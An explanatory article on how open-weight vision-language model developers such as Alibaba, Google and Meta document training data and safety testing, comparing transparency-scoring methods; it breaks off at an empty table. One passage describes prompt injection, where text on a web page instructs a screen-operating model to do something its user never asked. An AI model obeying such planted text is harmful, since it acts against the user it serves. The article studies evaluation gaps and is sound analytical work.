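# Safety documentation of open-weight vision-language models, and how to check what developers say about their training data

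## The models, the documents and the kinds of claim

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read scanned documents, describe photographs, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Many VLMs are open-weight, meaning the developer puts the trained parameters online and anyone can download, run and further train them. The documents that come with the weights are the main source of information on how the developer built the model, how it tested the model's safety, which uses it forbids, and what harmful material, such as sexual images, violence or hate speech, is in the training data. Readers mostly have to take the statements about harmful material on trust.

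The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) contains one such statement. The report describes a family of open-weight VLMs with 2 to 235 billion parameters, developed by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. For part of the training data, the team collected web pages that mix text and images. A small scoring model assigned each page to a domain, roughly a subject area, and the team then excluded "harmful or low-value categories". The report's examples are advertisements, promotional content and clickbait.

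A reader can check almost none of this. The team does not list the categories, the share of pages it removed or the scorer's error rate, and the pages themselves are not public. It is also unclear what the team means by "harmful". All three examples are low-value pages, and the team chose the categories after "validation experiments across domains", which may mean that it dropped whatever made the model perform worse. A reader cannot tell whether pornography or gore was a separate category. The sentence also covers only the mixed web pages. For its other large source, pairs of images and captions, the team describes rewriting, deduplication and rebalancing, but names no harmful category that it excluded.

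### Three parts, and where data enters

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts an image into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers, called features. The connector, which the Qwen team calls a merger, converts these features into a sequence of tokens, the units a language model processes (in text, a token is a word or a piece of one). The language model processes the image tokens together with the user's text and writes the answer. In Qwen3-VL, the connector compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token, so 256 features become 64 tokens. Qwen3-VL also has connectors that carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

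Two of Qwen3-VL's three parts existed before it. Its encoder began as SigLIP 2, which was trained at Google DeepMind on WebLI, a private Google collection of web images (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes its language model, Qwen3. Two companies therefore introduced training data, at several stages.

| Stage | Part that learns | Data |
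|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining (Google) | Vision encoder | 40 billion training examples from WebLI, which holds 10 billion images |
| Language-model pretraining (Alibaba) | Language model | 36 trillion tokens of text |
| Multimodal pretraining (Alibaba) | Connector alone at first, then all three parts | About 2.2 trillion tokens of images and text |
| Fine-tuning on example answers (Alibaba) | The joined model | About 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only |

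Other models write part of this data. For the image-caption pairs, the Qwen team used a version of its earlier Qwen2.5-VL to write a new caption for each image, guided by the original web text, and then removed duplicates by comparing only the new captions. An auditor who searched the original captions for slurs would be searching text that the model may never have been trained on, although the images were unchanged. The new captions also reflect what Qwen2.5-VL learned from its own training data. The team also used Qwen2.5-VL to extract text from PDF files for the language model, Qwen3, and used other Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for it.

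### What a claim about one stage leaves out

The exclusion sentence applies to one data source in multimodal pretraining. It does not cover the earlier training of the language model, which used about 17 times as many tokens as the whole multimodal stage, or of the encoder, which used WebLI. Fine-tuning has a separate filter that discards question-and-answer pairs with the potential to generate harmful content, but this filter does not apply to the earlier stages either.

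The fullest account of WebLI is a datasheet in *PaLI* (2022), a paper on an earlier Google VLM. Google's researchers counted 9,624,017,440 items. They removed images that classifiers identified as pornographic, but wrote that the collection "likely contains" material that people might find offensive, insulting or threatening. They did not annotate the items or release the filtering software or the data. Tschannen and colleagues added a filter against bias, for instance in how often each gender appears, but mention no further filter for sexual or violent images.

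Google's other documents do not fill this gap. The model card of PaliGemma 2, another VLM, lists filters that Google applied to WebLI, including ones against pornographic images and images paired with unsafe text. But it describes them as steps in training PaliGemma 2, so readers cannot assume that the data behind SigLIP 2 went through them, let alone credit them to Qwen3-VL. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the company also sampled natural images from WebLI to train a safety classifier for dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content. Some of those images may have been harmless examples for contrast, so the sampling is only weak evidence that WebLI held much harmful material, but it gives little reason to think that WebLI was free of such material.

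Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms and found that they often pass responsibility up the supply chain to the makers of the base model or down to users. In one multimodal model card from their collection, which is more candid than most, the developers concede that some unsuitable content survived filtering and that they know too little about the pretrained parts to trace inherited limitations. The model card in *PaLI* has "No" in the field for upstream dependencies, although a later field records that the model started from two existing pretrained models. The first field may refer only to other software systems, but a reader who stopped there would miss the inherited data.

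### Open weights and open data

A model is open-data when outsiders can also obtain the version of its training data that the developer used. Qwen3-VL (released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence) and SigLIP 2 are open-weight but not open-data.

An accurate description of a dataset can still fail to describe the data a model was trained on. Google's researchers gathered the version of WebLI described in the datasheet in 2021 and 2022 and planned to refresh it, so it is uncertain whether SigLIP 2 was trained on the same items. For PaLI, they kept only the 10% of image-text pairs in which the image and text matched best.

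Developers have reasons to withhold training data. One developer interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that some of his data was under copyright and that distributing it could bring legal trouble. Another feared that competitors would use a released dataset to build a rival product.

### The documents

Most users first see the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to state its properties, tests, limits and intended uses. A technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built and tested the model, and is usually the place to look for statements about training data. An acceptable use policy lists the uses that the developer forbids or restricts. The Apache 2.0 licence contains no such list, so a model released under it has one only if the developer writes it separately.

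Dataset documentation often takes the form of a datasheet, a fixed set of questions about a dataset, including whether the data might offend or threaten someone who viewed it directly. The public training summary is the newest of these documents. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish this summary of their training content using an official template.

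The same claim can appear in any of these documents with very different support, so it helps to identify first what kind of claim it is.

### Process, content and label claims

A process claim describes what the developer did, such as "we filtered the data for sexual content". Good evidence would be the filter's name and version, the removal threshold, error rates on a sample labelled by people, and the number of items removed, ideally with code that others can run. *DataComp* (2023) comes fairly close. It introduces CommonPool, a public pool of 12.8 billion image-text samples from the web. It scored captions with a named classifier of toxic language and chose a threshold of 0.1, on a scale from zero to one, after spot checks in a random subset of a million samples. Its image classifier reached 97.4 percent accuracy on a test set. It had no correct labels for the captions, so it chose the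 caption threshold by judgement.

Even a well-documented filter does not show that the filtered data is clean. If one percent of a billion images are sexual and the classifier misses 2.6 percent of them, 260,000 get through. The audit *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) estimates that 130 million samples in CommonPool, about one percent of the pool, passed the filter despite coming from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as "not safe for work" (NSFW). A website's category is only a rough guide to a particular image, and the auditors call for further study of the images. They did find sexually explicit captions that the filter had missed, and DataComp's makers had no measured error rate for captions.

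Some developers distinguish between filtering their data and guaranteeing the result. *MONET* (2026), a paper on an open image-text dataset, describes its blocklist of stock-photo sites as an exclusion control that does not amount to legal clearance. It also warns that distressing content may remain despite filtering.

A content claim is about how much of the data falls into a given harm category, whether none or some percentage. (A harm category is a defined class of harmful content, and deciding its boundaries takes work.) The evidence is a count from a random sample of the final dataset, made by people or by a classifier with known error rates. *RedCaps* (2021), which introduced a dataset of captioned images from the forum site Reddit, reports a manual check of 50,000 random images that found one containing nudity. If the check missed nothing, the true rate is very probably below 95 in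 a million (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence for one find in a sample of that size). This is strong evidence that nudity is rare in the dataset, but it doesn't apply to hateful captions. It also couldn't have supported a claim of zero, which would require checking every item or using a classifier that never misses.

In a label claim, the developer says it has marked items by category. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the Qwen team annotated more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, fields, domains and safety. Anyone who had such labels could count the harmful items, but the report gives no safety categories, counts or error rates for the annotation. It says the labels support filtering and data mixing, but not what the team did with text that scored badly, so readers can't conclude that the team removed unsafe text.

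To support a label claim, a developer would publish the category definitions, the instructions to annotators, the number of items in each category and the agreement between its labels and human judgement. The Qwen team has published part of this for Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that several Qwen models voted on each label and that the labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against human annotation. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. However, an overall score can be high even if the labels in one category are poor, and this score applies only to Qwen3Guard's training data, so it does not show how accurate the labels on the 30 trillion tokens are.

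*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which the Qwen team cites for its sorting of web pages, is a fuller example. The researchers defined 24 topics and 24 formats, trained small classifiers to imitate a large model's labels, and ran the classifiers on a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They released the definitions, prompts, code and annotated corpus, so anyone can check and dispute the label on any page. The Qwen team does not say whether it used these categories or its own.

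Its sentence about exclusion is therefore a process claim that includes a label claim, because the scorer must have assigned every page to a domain before the team could exclude any. Many readers will infer a content claim, that the data contains nothing harmful, which the team never made.

### Three levels of access

How far an outsider can test these claims depends on access. If the data is public, a checker can draw a sample and count what it contains, as the auditors of CommonPool did. Even then, most researchers may not inspect images they suspect are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing it is illegal.

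A checker who has only the public weights can study how the model responds to harmful images, or try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data.

A cooperating developer can let the checker run classifiers on the private corpus. It can also offer a proof of training data (a procedure that shows which data produced the released weights) or an attestation (a signed statement from secure hardware that a given program ran on given data).

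Access can differ between parts of a model. Outsiders currently have access only to Qwen3-VL's weights. Alibaba could open the text and multimodal corpora it holds, but the images used in the encoder's initial training would stay closed unless Google also agreed to open them.

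## Scoring how much a developer has published

A documentation score measures how much a developer has disclosed about a model, not whether the disclosures are true or the model is safe. Scoring is still a useful first step, because testing a claim about training data requires knowing exactly what the developer claimed and what evidence it gave. Researchers have scored documentation in three main ways: counting safety-related words, checking for a long list of specific disclosures, and reading every document for the answer to one question. The same model can score very differently depending on the method.

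### The procedure

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the most thorough scoring project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses, and a VLM is one kind.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, and most of the steps below follow its method.

1. Fix the model version and the date, and save a copy of each page on that date. A company may have dozens of models with different documents, and it can edit a web page at any time. Wan and colleagues scored one flagship model per company. For Alibaba they chose Qwen 3, which takes only text, so Alibaba's score is not a score for Qwen3-VL.

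2. Collect every official document: the model card, technical report, licence, acceptable use policy, dataset documentation, code repository and any safety pages on the developer's website. For a VLM, add the documents for the vision encoder and the language model it started from. Search in the developer's own language too. AI agents help with this step, but a person has to check what they find. When Wan and colleagues compared an agent with their own team on six companies, the agent found information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on 8. It did worst on training data and computing power, where the answer usually lies deep inside one long report. It also returned passages that only looked relevant.

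3. Write the indicators before scoring anything. An indicator is a yes-or-no question about one disclosure, with a rule for passing and an example of an answer that would pass. Without a strict rule, vague statements earn credit. In earlier editions of the index, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 rule asks for the capabilities that the company specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. For a VLM, an indicator might ask how many sexual images the developer removed. The rule could require a number and the data source it applies to, and a passing answer would be "we removed 1.3 percent of our 2 billion web images as sexual content".

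4. Have two people score every indicator independently, then settle their disagreements by discussion. Wan and colleagues' scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 scores and differed on 138. Some of that agreement is luck. Before the companies replied, the average score was about 31 out of 100, and two people who each passed 31 percent of the indicators at random would agree 57 percent of the time.

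5. Let the developer reply. Companies had a week to respond to their first scores, and on average they clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 disclosures. The average score rose by 9.71 points. Replies correct real mistakes, but they also favour companies with staff to spare for writing them. It is best to publish the scores from before and after the reply, and to mark anything that the developer first made public in its reply.

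6. Publish the evidence for each score. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* is a good model (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models). For each indicator it gives the score, the passages the scorers relied on, their web address, the reason for the score, the pass rule and a sample answer. A reader who disagrees can point to the passage or to the rule.

### Counting keywords

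The easiest method is to search model cards for safety-related words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 500 models most downloaded as of January 11, 2026 on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open weights. Its keywords cover 12 categories of risk from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper also records licences and acceptable use policies.

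| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Models with more downloads did not have more thorough cards, where "thorough" means only that a card contains many of the listed keywords. Downloads explained less than one percent of the variation in the number of keywords (R² below 0.01), so a high download count is no reason to expect good safety documentation. The developer's identity was a better guide, since cards from Meta and Google had many keywords and Qwen cards had few. All 500 models are popular, so the survey can't show whether obscure models have worse cards.

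That is a weak measure, because a keyword can appear in a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues themselves found that safety sections often rely on statements such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested. They propose a separate safety card to fix this. Many of the keywords are also ordinary words. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a heading such as "Model capabilities" is enough to put a card in both categories. These were the two most common categories, found in 288 and 256 cards. Similarly, a sentence about synthetic captions would count towards obscene and abusive content because "synthetic" is a keyword for that category, and a mention of a software "environment" would count towards environmental impact.

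The list also omits "toxic", "NSFW", "pornographic" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), so a developer that wrote "we filtered NSFW and toxic images" would get no credit for it. Chae and colleagues give no separate rule for what makes a field "safety-specific". If they used the keywords, as seems likely, the 75.2 percent probably overstates how many cards contain real safety information.

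The 21.2 percent for acceptable use policies excludes Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, which is on the company's website, because the model cards and licences don't refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2 percent of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the share to 40.4 percent. Wan and colleagues, who searched company websites, gave Alibaba three of the five points for acceptable use policies. Excluding the policy makes sense if the survey is measuring whether people who download the weights will learn of the restrictions, but not if it is measuring whether the developer has written any. A survey should state its rule for counting policies next to the percentage.

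### Scoring indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators worth one point each. They cover how a company built its model (34), the model itself (30), and its distribution and use (36). In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14 each.

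The average in 2024 was 58, but the test has since changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators the same, altered 36 and wrote 55 new ones, several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline in openness is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training corpus in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so a citation dated 2026 refers to the same edition.

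Twenty of the indicators are about training data:

- Twelve cover acquisition. They ask which methods the company used to get data, which public datasets it took, what its web crawler is called and how sites can opt out, which of its own products supplied user data and how it told those users, whom it licensed data from and what it paid, who created new data and under what instructions and working conditions, and which models wrote synthetic data and for what purpose.
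- Three cover processing: the methods the company used to turn raw data into training data, the purpose of each method, and how the company carried it out.
- Five cover properties: the size of the data, its mix of languages, its mix of domains, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild it.

On average, companies earned 31 percent of the points for acquisition and 15 percent for properties. Eight of the 13 got nothing for properties. Five companies had an open-weight flagship:

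| Developer and model | Input | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) | Whole index (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Text | 12 | 5 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Text | 11 | 0 | 66 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Text | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Text and images | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Text | 2 | 1 | 26 |

IBM also earned all three points for processing, which gives it 20 out of 20. Alibaba earned none of the processing points and scored 3 in total, for naming the models that wrote its synthetic data, explaining what that data was for, and stating the number of training tokens. Under all three processing indicators, the scorers quoted the Qwen team's statement that it annotated 30 trillion tokens for safety and other properties, but they gave zero each time because the team did not describe its specific methods, purposes or techniques.

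According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta passed the indicator on acquisition methods with a short statement that it used public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public posts on Instagram and Facebook. The statement tells a reader where the data came from, but not how many of the images were violent or sexual. None of the 20 indicators covers the prevalence of any kind of harmful content, meaning the share of items in the dataset that belong to a harm category, so a developer could earn all 20 points without giving any figure for it. The processing indicators come closest, since their sample answers mention removing toxic data and CSAM.

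A company can even earn a point without disclosing the information an indicator covers. If it buys data from contractors, it passes the indicator on working conditions by stating that it doesn't know the conditions. It passes the one on payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Wan and colleagues made these allowances because companies sometimes depend on others for the facts. The allowances are fair to companies, but a reader who sees only the total may assume that the facts are public.

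A zero is also easy to misread, because a company may have done the work without publishing it. The Qwen team reports that human annotators checked some of the answers in its training data. It presumably gave them instructions, but Alibaba scored zero for instructions because the team did not publish any. To pass one of the index's risk indicators, a company must have evaluated its model's risks before release and published the results at release. Nine of the 13 companies failed, and the score alone does not show whether each company ran no tests or kept the results private.

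The totals also depend on who gathered the evidence. Seven companies, including Meta, prepared their own reports for the index. Wan and colleagues prepared the other six, including Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, and these scored about half as much on average. Companies that wrote their own reports could add information that no outsider would have found. They also seem to be more open in general. On six indicators where any evidence must already be public, such as released code or a change log, they averaged 4.6 points against 3.5 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one in the totals, so Meta's five-point lead over Alibaba is poor evidence that its public documents are better.

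The larger problem for someone choosing an open-weight VLM is that the index includes only one, Llama 4. A company's score for a text model can't be used as a score for its VLM.

#### Giving safety more weight

The index gives a change log as much weight as a risk evaluation. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) instead gave 45 percent of the total score to safety tests and severe risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons. Their program searched the web for documentation of 50 models, and three language models then voted on whether each field was described in detail, only mentioned or absent. The whole process cost less than three dollars.

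Models lost the most points for missing information on deception (148 points, or 74 percent of those available), hallucination (124, or 62 percent) and child safety tests (116, or 58 percent). Each of these fields is worth four points per model, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. The missing child safety information is especially relevant to VLMs, because users can show them photographs of children.

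Mamirov and colleagues do not report how well the language models' votes matched human scores, and if the program's search missed a document, the program would mark it as absent. The choice of fields and weights also greatly affects the scores. xAI got about 80 percent in the Atlas, among the best results, but 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. The two projects scored different Grok models, which may explain part of the difference. The Atlas also gives much of its weight to subjects that xAI's newer model card covers at length, such as refusals and resistance to attack, and very little to computing power, for which the Stanford index has nine indicators.

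Mamirov and colleagues also graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, and about 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A search for a particular heading or phrase will therefore miss many cards that cover the subject in other words, which is another reason to have people read the documents.

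### Reading for one question

In a narrower survey, people can read all the documentation themselves. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, checked which developers had published a safety evaluation of their speech models, and in which languages. They included every model they could identify that accepts speech and follows open-ended instructions, but only the newest version in each family. This gave 38 models, four of them proprietary. For each model, they read the model card, the technical report and any accompanying paper.

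Only 11 of the 38 models had a documented safety evaluation, and only three of those evaluations covered any language besides English. That count excludes three models whose developers addressed safety in their documents but didn't name the languages tested. The exclusion makes sense for a survey about languages, but counting every model whose developer addressed safety would give 14, or 37 percent instead of 29.

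This method gives a clear answer that others can check, and it covers a defined group of models. However, it gives no credit for anything outside the question, and a "yes" doesn't show how good the evaluation was. A "no" means that Savoldi and colleagues found no published evaluation, though the developer may have tested the model and kept the results private.

Savoldi and colleagues also tested eight speech models using RedVox, their new set of harmful and stereotyping requests. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal had the broadest documented evaluation in the survey, with speech in eight languages, but it gave unsafe answers 16.1 percent of the time in the RedVox test, the second-worst result of the eight models. Good documentation had not made the model safe, but it may still have helped users, who at least knew what Microsoft had tested, even though the test data was not public.

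Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the same approach to training data. Its analysts found that none of the 16 notable open releases they checked included the "data recipe" requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The result is a useful warning against calling open-weight models open-source, but the check would not distinguish a release that described most of its data from one that described none.

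### One invented card, three results

The following card is for Lantern-VL, an invented open-weight model.

> Lantern-VL answers questions about images and can read charts and scanned documents. We crawled 400 million image-text pairs from the web, added synthetic captions and removed unsafe images. Like similar models, Lantern-VL may hallucinate, show bias or repeat stereotypes. We recommend testing it in your own environment before use. It is released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

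Judged by Chae and colleagues' keywords, the card looks fairly thorough because it has words from 7 of the 12 risk categories. Four of the seven matches are accidental. "Capabilities" matches both information security and weapons, "synthetic" matches obscene content, and "environment" matches environmental impact. The other three matches come from the disclaimer about hallucination, bias and stereotypes. The only safety measure on the card, the removal of unsafe images, adds nothing to the score because "unsafe" is not a keyword.

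On the Stanford index's 20 data indicators, the card would probably earn two points, one for disclosing the acquisition methods (crawling and synthetic data) and one for the size of the data. Careful scorers might disagree about a third, the purpose of the synthetic data, because the developer mentions captions but doesn't say why it wanted new ones. Mentioning the removal of unsafe images again earns nothing, because the rule requires developers to disclose all their processing methods and this developer doesn't say whether this was the only one.

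A reader asking Savoldi and colleagues' question would record that the developer has documented no safety evaluation, because neither a warning that the model may show bias nor advice that users should run their own tests is a test result.

Now suppose the developer did test Lantern-VL before release, and described the English-language tests in a report on its website that the card doesn't link to. If the scorers find that report, only one of the results changes:

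| Method | Card alone | Card and safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword categories in the card | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Data indicators | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Documented safety evaluation | No | Yes |

The developer did the same work in both cases, but if it is scored on the model card alone, it gets the same "no" as a developer that never tested its model.

None of the three methods, used as designed, would help much in checking the claim "removed unsafe images". Someone who cares about that claim would need to write indicators for the evidence a process claim requires: the categories counted as unsafe, the data sources filtered, the number of images removed and the classifier's error rate. Lantern-VL's card would score zero out of four on these, a more useful result for this purpose than any in the table.

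### The missing survey of VLMs

No published survey seems to cover the documentation of VLMs alone, whether open-weight or closed. Chae and colleagues do not report separate results for models that accept images. Mamirov and colleagues included vision and multimodal models among their 50, but reported results by provider and subject. Savoldi and colleagues chose their 38 models for their speech input, though some also accept images. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents AI models as trading cards, compares the documentation of 28 recent models from nine developers and is not limited to VLMs either.

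The percentages in these surveys are therefore only rough guides to what a VLM's documents are likely to contain. Savoldi and colleagues' design would be the easiest to adapt. Researchers would list every open-weight model that accepts images and answers in text, keep the newest version in each family, and read all of that version's documents for a few specific disclosures. Two people could probably do this for several dozen models in a few weeks.

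## What developers of open-weight vision-language models publish

There is no survey of VLMs to rely on, so finding out what their developers disclose means reading the documents. The table below compares four recent models: Qwen3-VL from Alibaba, Gemma 4 from Google, Muse Glimmer from Meta, and Apertus 1.5 from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre.

"Detailed" means that the developer gives names, numbers or methods that a reader could check. "Asserted" means that the developer makes a claim but gives little or nothing to check it with. "Absent" means that the subject doesn't appear in the documents in the first row. A dash means no rating. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

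The ratings date from 6 December 2026. The Qwen3-VL ratings are based on the main text of the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, and the Gemma 4 ratings on Google DeepMind's model card and the Gemma team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The Muse Glimmer ratings are based on a copy of Meta's model card reposted by Unsloth, a company that distributes compressed versions of open models. The Apertus 1.5 ratings are based on *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026).

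| | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 | Muse Glimmer | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents rated | Technical report (2025) | Model card and technical report (July 2026) | Model card, reposted copy (August 2026) | Technical report (2026) |
| Sources of training data | Detailed for some sources, asserted for web images | Asserted: broad types only | Asserted: one sentence | Detailed: every dataset, with version and licence |
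| Filtering of harmful data | Asserted: two filters | Asserted: CSAM, sensitive data, "safety" | Absent | Detailed: own filters for text, publishers' filters for images |
| Harm categories named for the data | Absent | Asserted: CSAM | Absent | Asserted: toxic text |
| Harm categories named for the model's behaviour | Absent | Detailed: five, most with examples | Asserted: four broad risk areas | Detailed: nine areas of manual testing |
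| Safety tests with images | Absent | Asserted: results in words only | Asserted: no results | Detailed: public test, scores, comparisons |
| Red teaming | Absent | – | Asserted: adversarial test sets | Asserted: manual tests, criteria withheld |
| Use policy | Absent, though Alibaba has one on its website | – | Asserted: the copy lacks the link | Detailed: users accept it before downloading |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

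These four models show how much developers' documentation can differ even when the licence is the same, but they are too few to show how common any practice is. NVIDIA, Mistral and the developers of InternVL, GLM, Kimi and Molmo also release open-weight VLMs. The Qwen3-VL column doesn't cover Alibaba's newer models that accept images, such as Qwen3.6-27B.

### Detailed recipes, little on safety

The Qwen team gives numbers for much of its training data. To teach Qwen3-VL to read text in images, it collected 30 million images in-house and synthesized about 30 million more samples in additional languages. For documents, it used 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 300,000 from each of ten document types. It also used more than 60 million school and university exercises. For locating objects in pictures, it names the public datasets it started from, including COCO,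 Objects365 and OpenImages.

Another laboratory could copy much of this method but couldn't obtain the same data. The in-house images and the 4 million "internal documents" that the team used alongside the PDFs are not public. The team doesn't say what kind of documents these are.

The report makes only two claims about harmful training data, that the team excluded "harmful or low-value" web pages and that it removed fine-tuning examples that could generate harmful content. The second filter is part of a set of rules that also catches repetitive, incomplete and badly formatted answers. Simple rules, such as a list of banned words, can catch obvious cases but would miss a harmless-looking question about a harmful picture. The team doesn't publish the rules or the number of examples removed.

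The evaluation has the same gap. The team reports more than 60 scores for its largest model on visual tests, from geometry problems to hour-long videos, and none of them measures how the model responds to a harmful request. Readers could easily mistake one group of tests for safety tests because it is labeled "Alignment", a word that AI safety researchers use for making a model behave as people intend. Of the three tests in that group, one checks whether the model misperceives images, and the other two check whether it follows complicated instructions.

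Similarly, in the account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which the team rewarded good answers, "preference alignment" means rewarding answers for being helpful, accurate and well written. The problems the team set out to correct were language mixing, repetition and formatting errors.

The missing tests matter more for Qwen3-VL than for a model that only captions photographs, because its developers also trained it to operate computers and phones from screenshots. The largest version completes about 64 percent of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test that uses real phone apps. An attacker can put text on a web page that instructs such a model to do something its user never asked for, which is known as prompt injection. The Qwen3-VL report gives no results for this kind of attack.

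The Apache licence also has no list of forbidden uses. Neither the Qwen cards nor the licences that Chae and colleagues surveyed in January 2026 mention Alibaba's separate usage policy, and that policy probably does not bind a user who accepted only the Apache licence.

Alibaba may have run safety tests without publishing them, but a company deploying Qwen3-VL can't rely on the report for any part of its safety assessment. It has to run the tests itself or find someone else's results.

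### Named filters without methods

Google's description of Gemma 4's training data is much shorter. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the pretraining data as a "large-scale, diverse collection" of web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff date of January 2025. The model card adds that the text covers more than 140 languages, but its only added detail about the images is that there is a wide range of them. Both documents introduce their safety sections by calling "provenance and security" paramount for open models, yet the card doesn't give the source of any of the images.

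The card does name three kinds of filtering:

- "Rigorous" filtering for CSAM at multiple stages of data preparation.
- Automated removal of "certain personal information and other sensitive data".
- Filtering for quality and safety "in line with our policies".

Google gives no counts for any of these, and its most specific description of a method is "automated techniques". The card doesn't explain how Google detected CSAM, how many stages there were, how many items it removed or how often the detection fails. The word "certain" also leaves unclear which personal information stayed in the data. The technical report's paragraph on pretraining filters is a single sentence about their purpose, which is to keep test questions out of the training data and to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and of the model reciting its sources. It doesn't say whether the safety filter was applied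 to images.

Google says its CSAM filter aims to "ensure the exclusion" of illegal content, which is a stronger promise than current methods can support. *Position* (2026), a paper on stopping image generators from producing CSAM, explains that complete removal is hard to guarantee because detection tools make mistakes, the datasets are enormous, and reviewing the material harms the people who do it. It adds that outsiders can hardly study the filters because they have no access to the data. Gemma 4 generates text rather than images, so the risk is different, but the detection problem is the same. Google's claim is best read as meaning that it looked for CSAM and removed what it found. Google could support that claim by publishing the type of detection it used and the number of matches, without showing anyone an illegal image.

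The third filter is harder to interpret because it refers to Google's policies on what the model may produce. They cover five kinds of content: child sexual abuse and exploitation, dangerous content such as promoting suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment. A model can learn from news photographs of a war and still refuse to encourage violence, so banning an output doesn't imply that Google removed every related image from the training data. A reader who records the five categories as "harmful content removed from training data" would be attributing to Google a claim it didn't make.

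It is also unclear whether the filtering claims apply to Gemma 4's vision encoders. Four of the five model sizes have an encoder, with 150 or 550 million parameters. The team froze the encoder while training the rest of the model, so it must have learned from images earlier. The report's section on the encoders describes their size and design but not those images.

The 12-billion-parameter version avoids this problem because it has no encoder. A single layer with 35 million parameters converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into input for the language model, and the team trained the whole model from scratch. A claim about this version's training data therefore can't leave out data used to train a separate encoder. This makes it easier to trace what the model learned from, although Google's filtering claims are no more specific for the 12B model than for the others.

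The safety results are as vague as the filtering claims. The card reports test scores for mathematics, coding and image understanding to a tenth of a percentage point. For safety, Google reports "minimal policy violations" with both text and images, "significant improvements" over earlier Gemma models, and few unjustified refusals. Without violation rates, readers can't tell whether violations fell from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, since "minimal" could describe either final figure.

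### Testing the model or the whole system

Google states in its card that it ran all its safety tests "without safety filters", meaning without the separate software that a company can use to screen every question and answer when it offers a model through its own website. This detail is useful because people who download open weights get only the model, so tests of the model alone are the ones that apply to them.

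In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run as an agent on home computers. According to the model card, as reposted by Unsloth, Meta built adversarial test sets for common uses, including chat and questions about images, then evaluated systems in which safeguards filtered the model's inputs and outputs. The card gives no scores for these tests. Meta advises developers to add such safeguards, so the tests match the use it recommends, but they don't show how the model behaves without them.

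The safety scores Meta gives for Muse Glimmer cover its work as an agent. CI Memories checks whether the model reveals personal information in the wrong context, and Siren AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack the model. Lower scores are better on both tests.

| Model | Privacy violations | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
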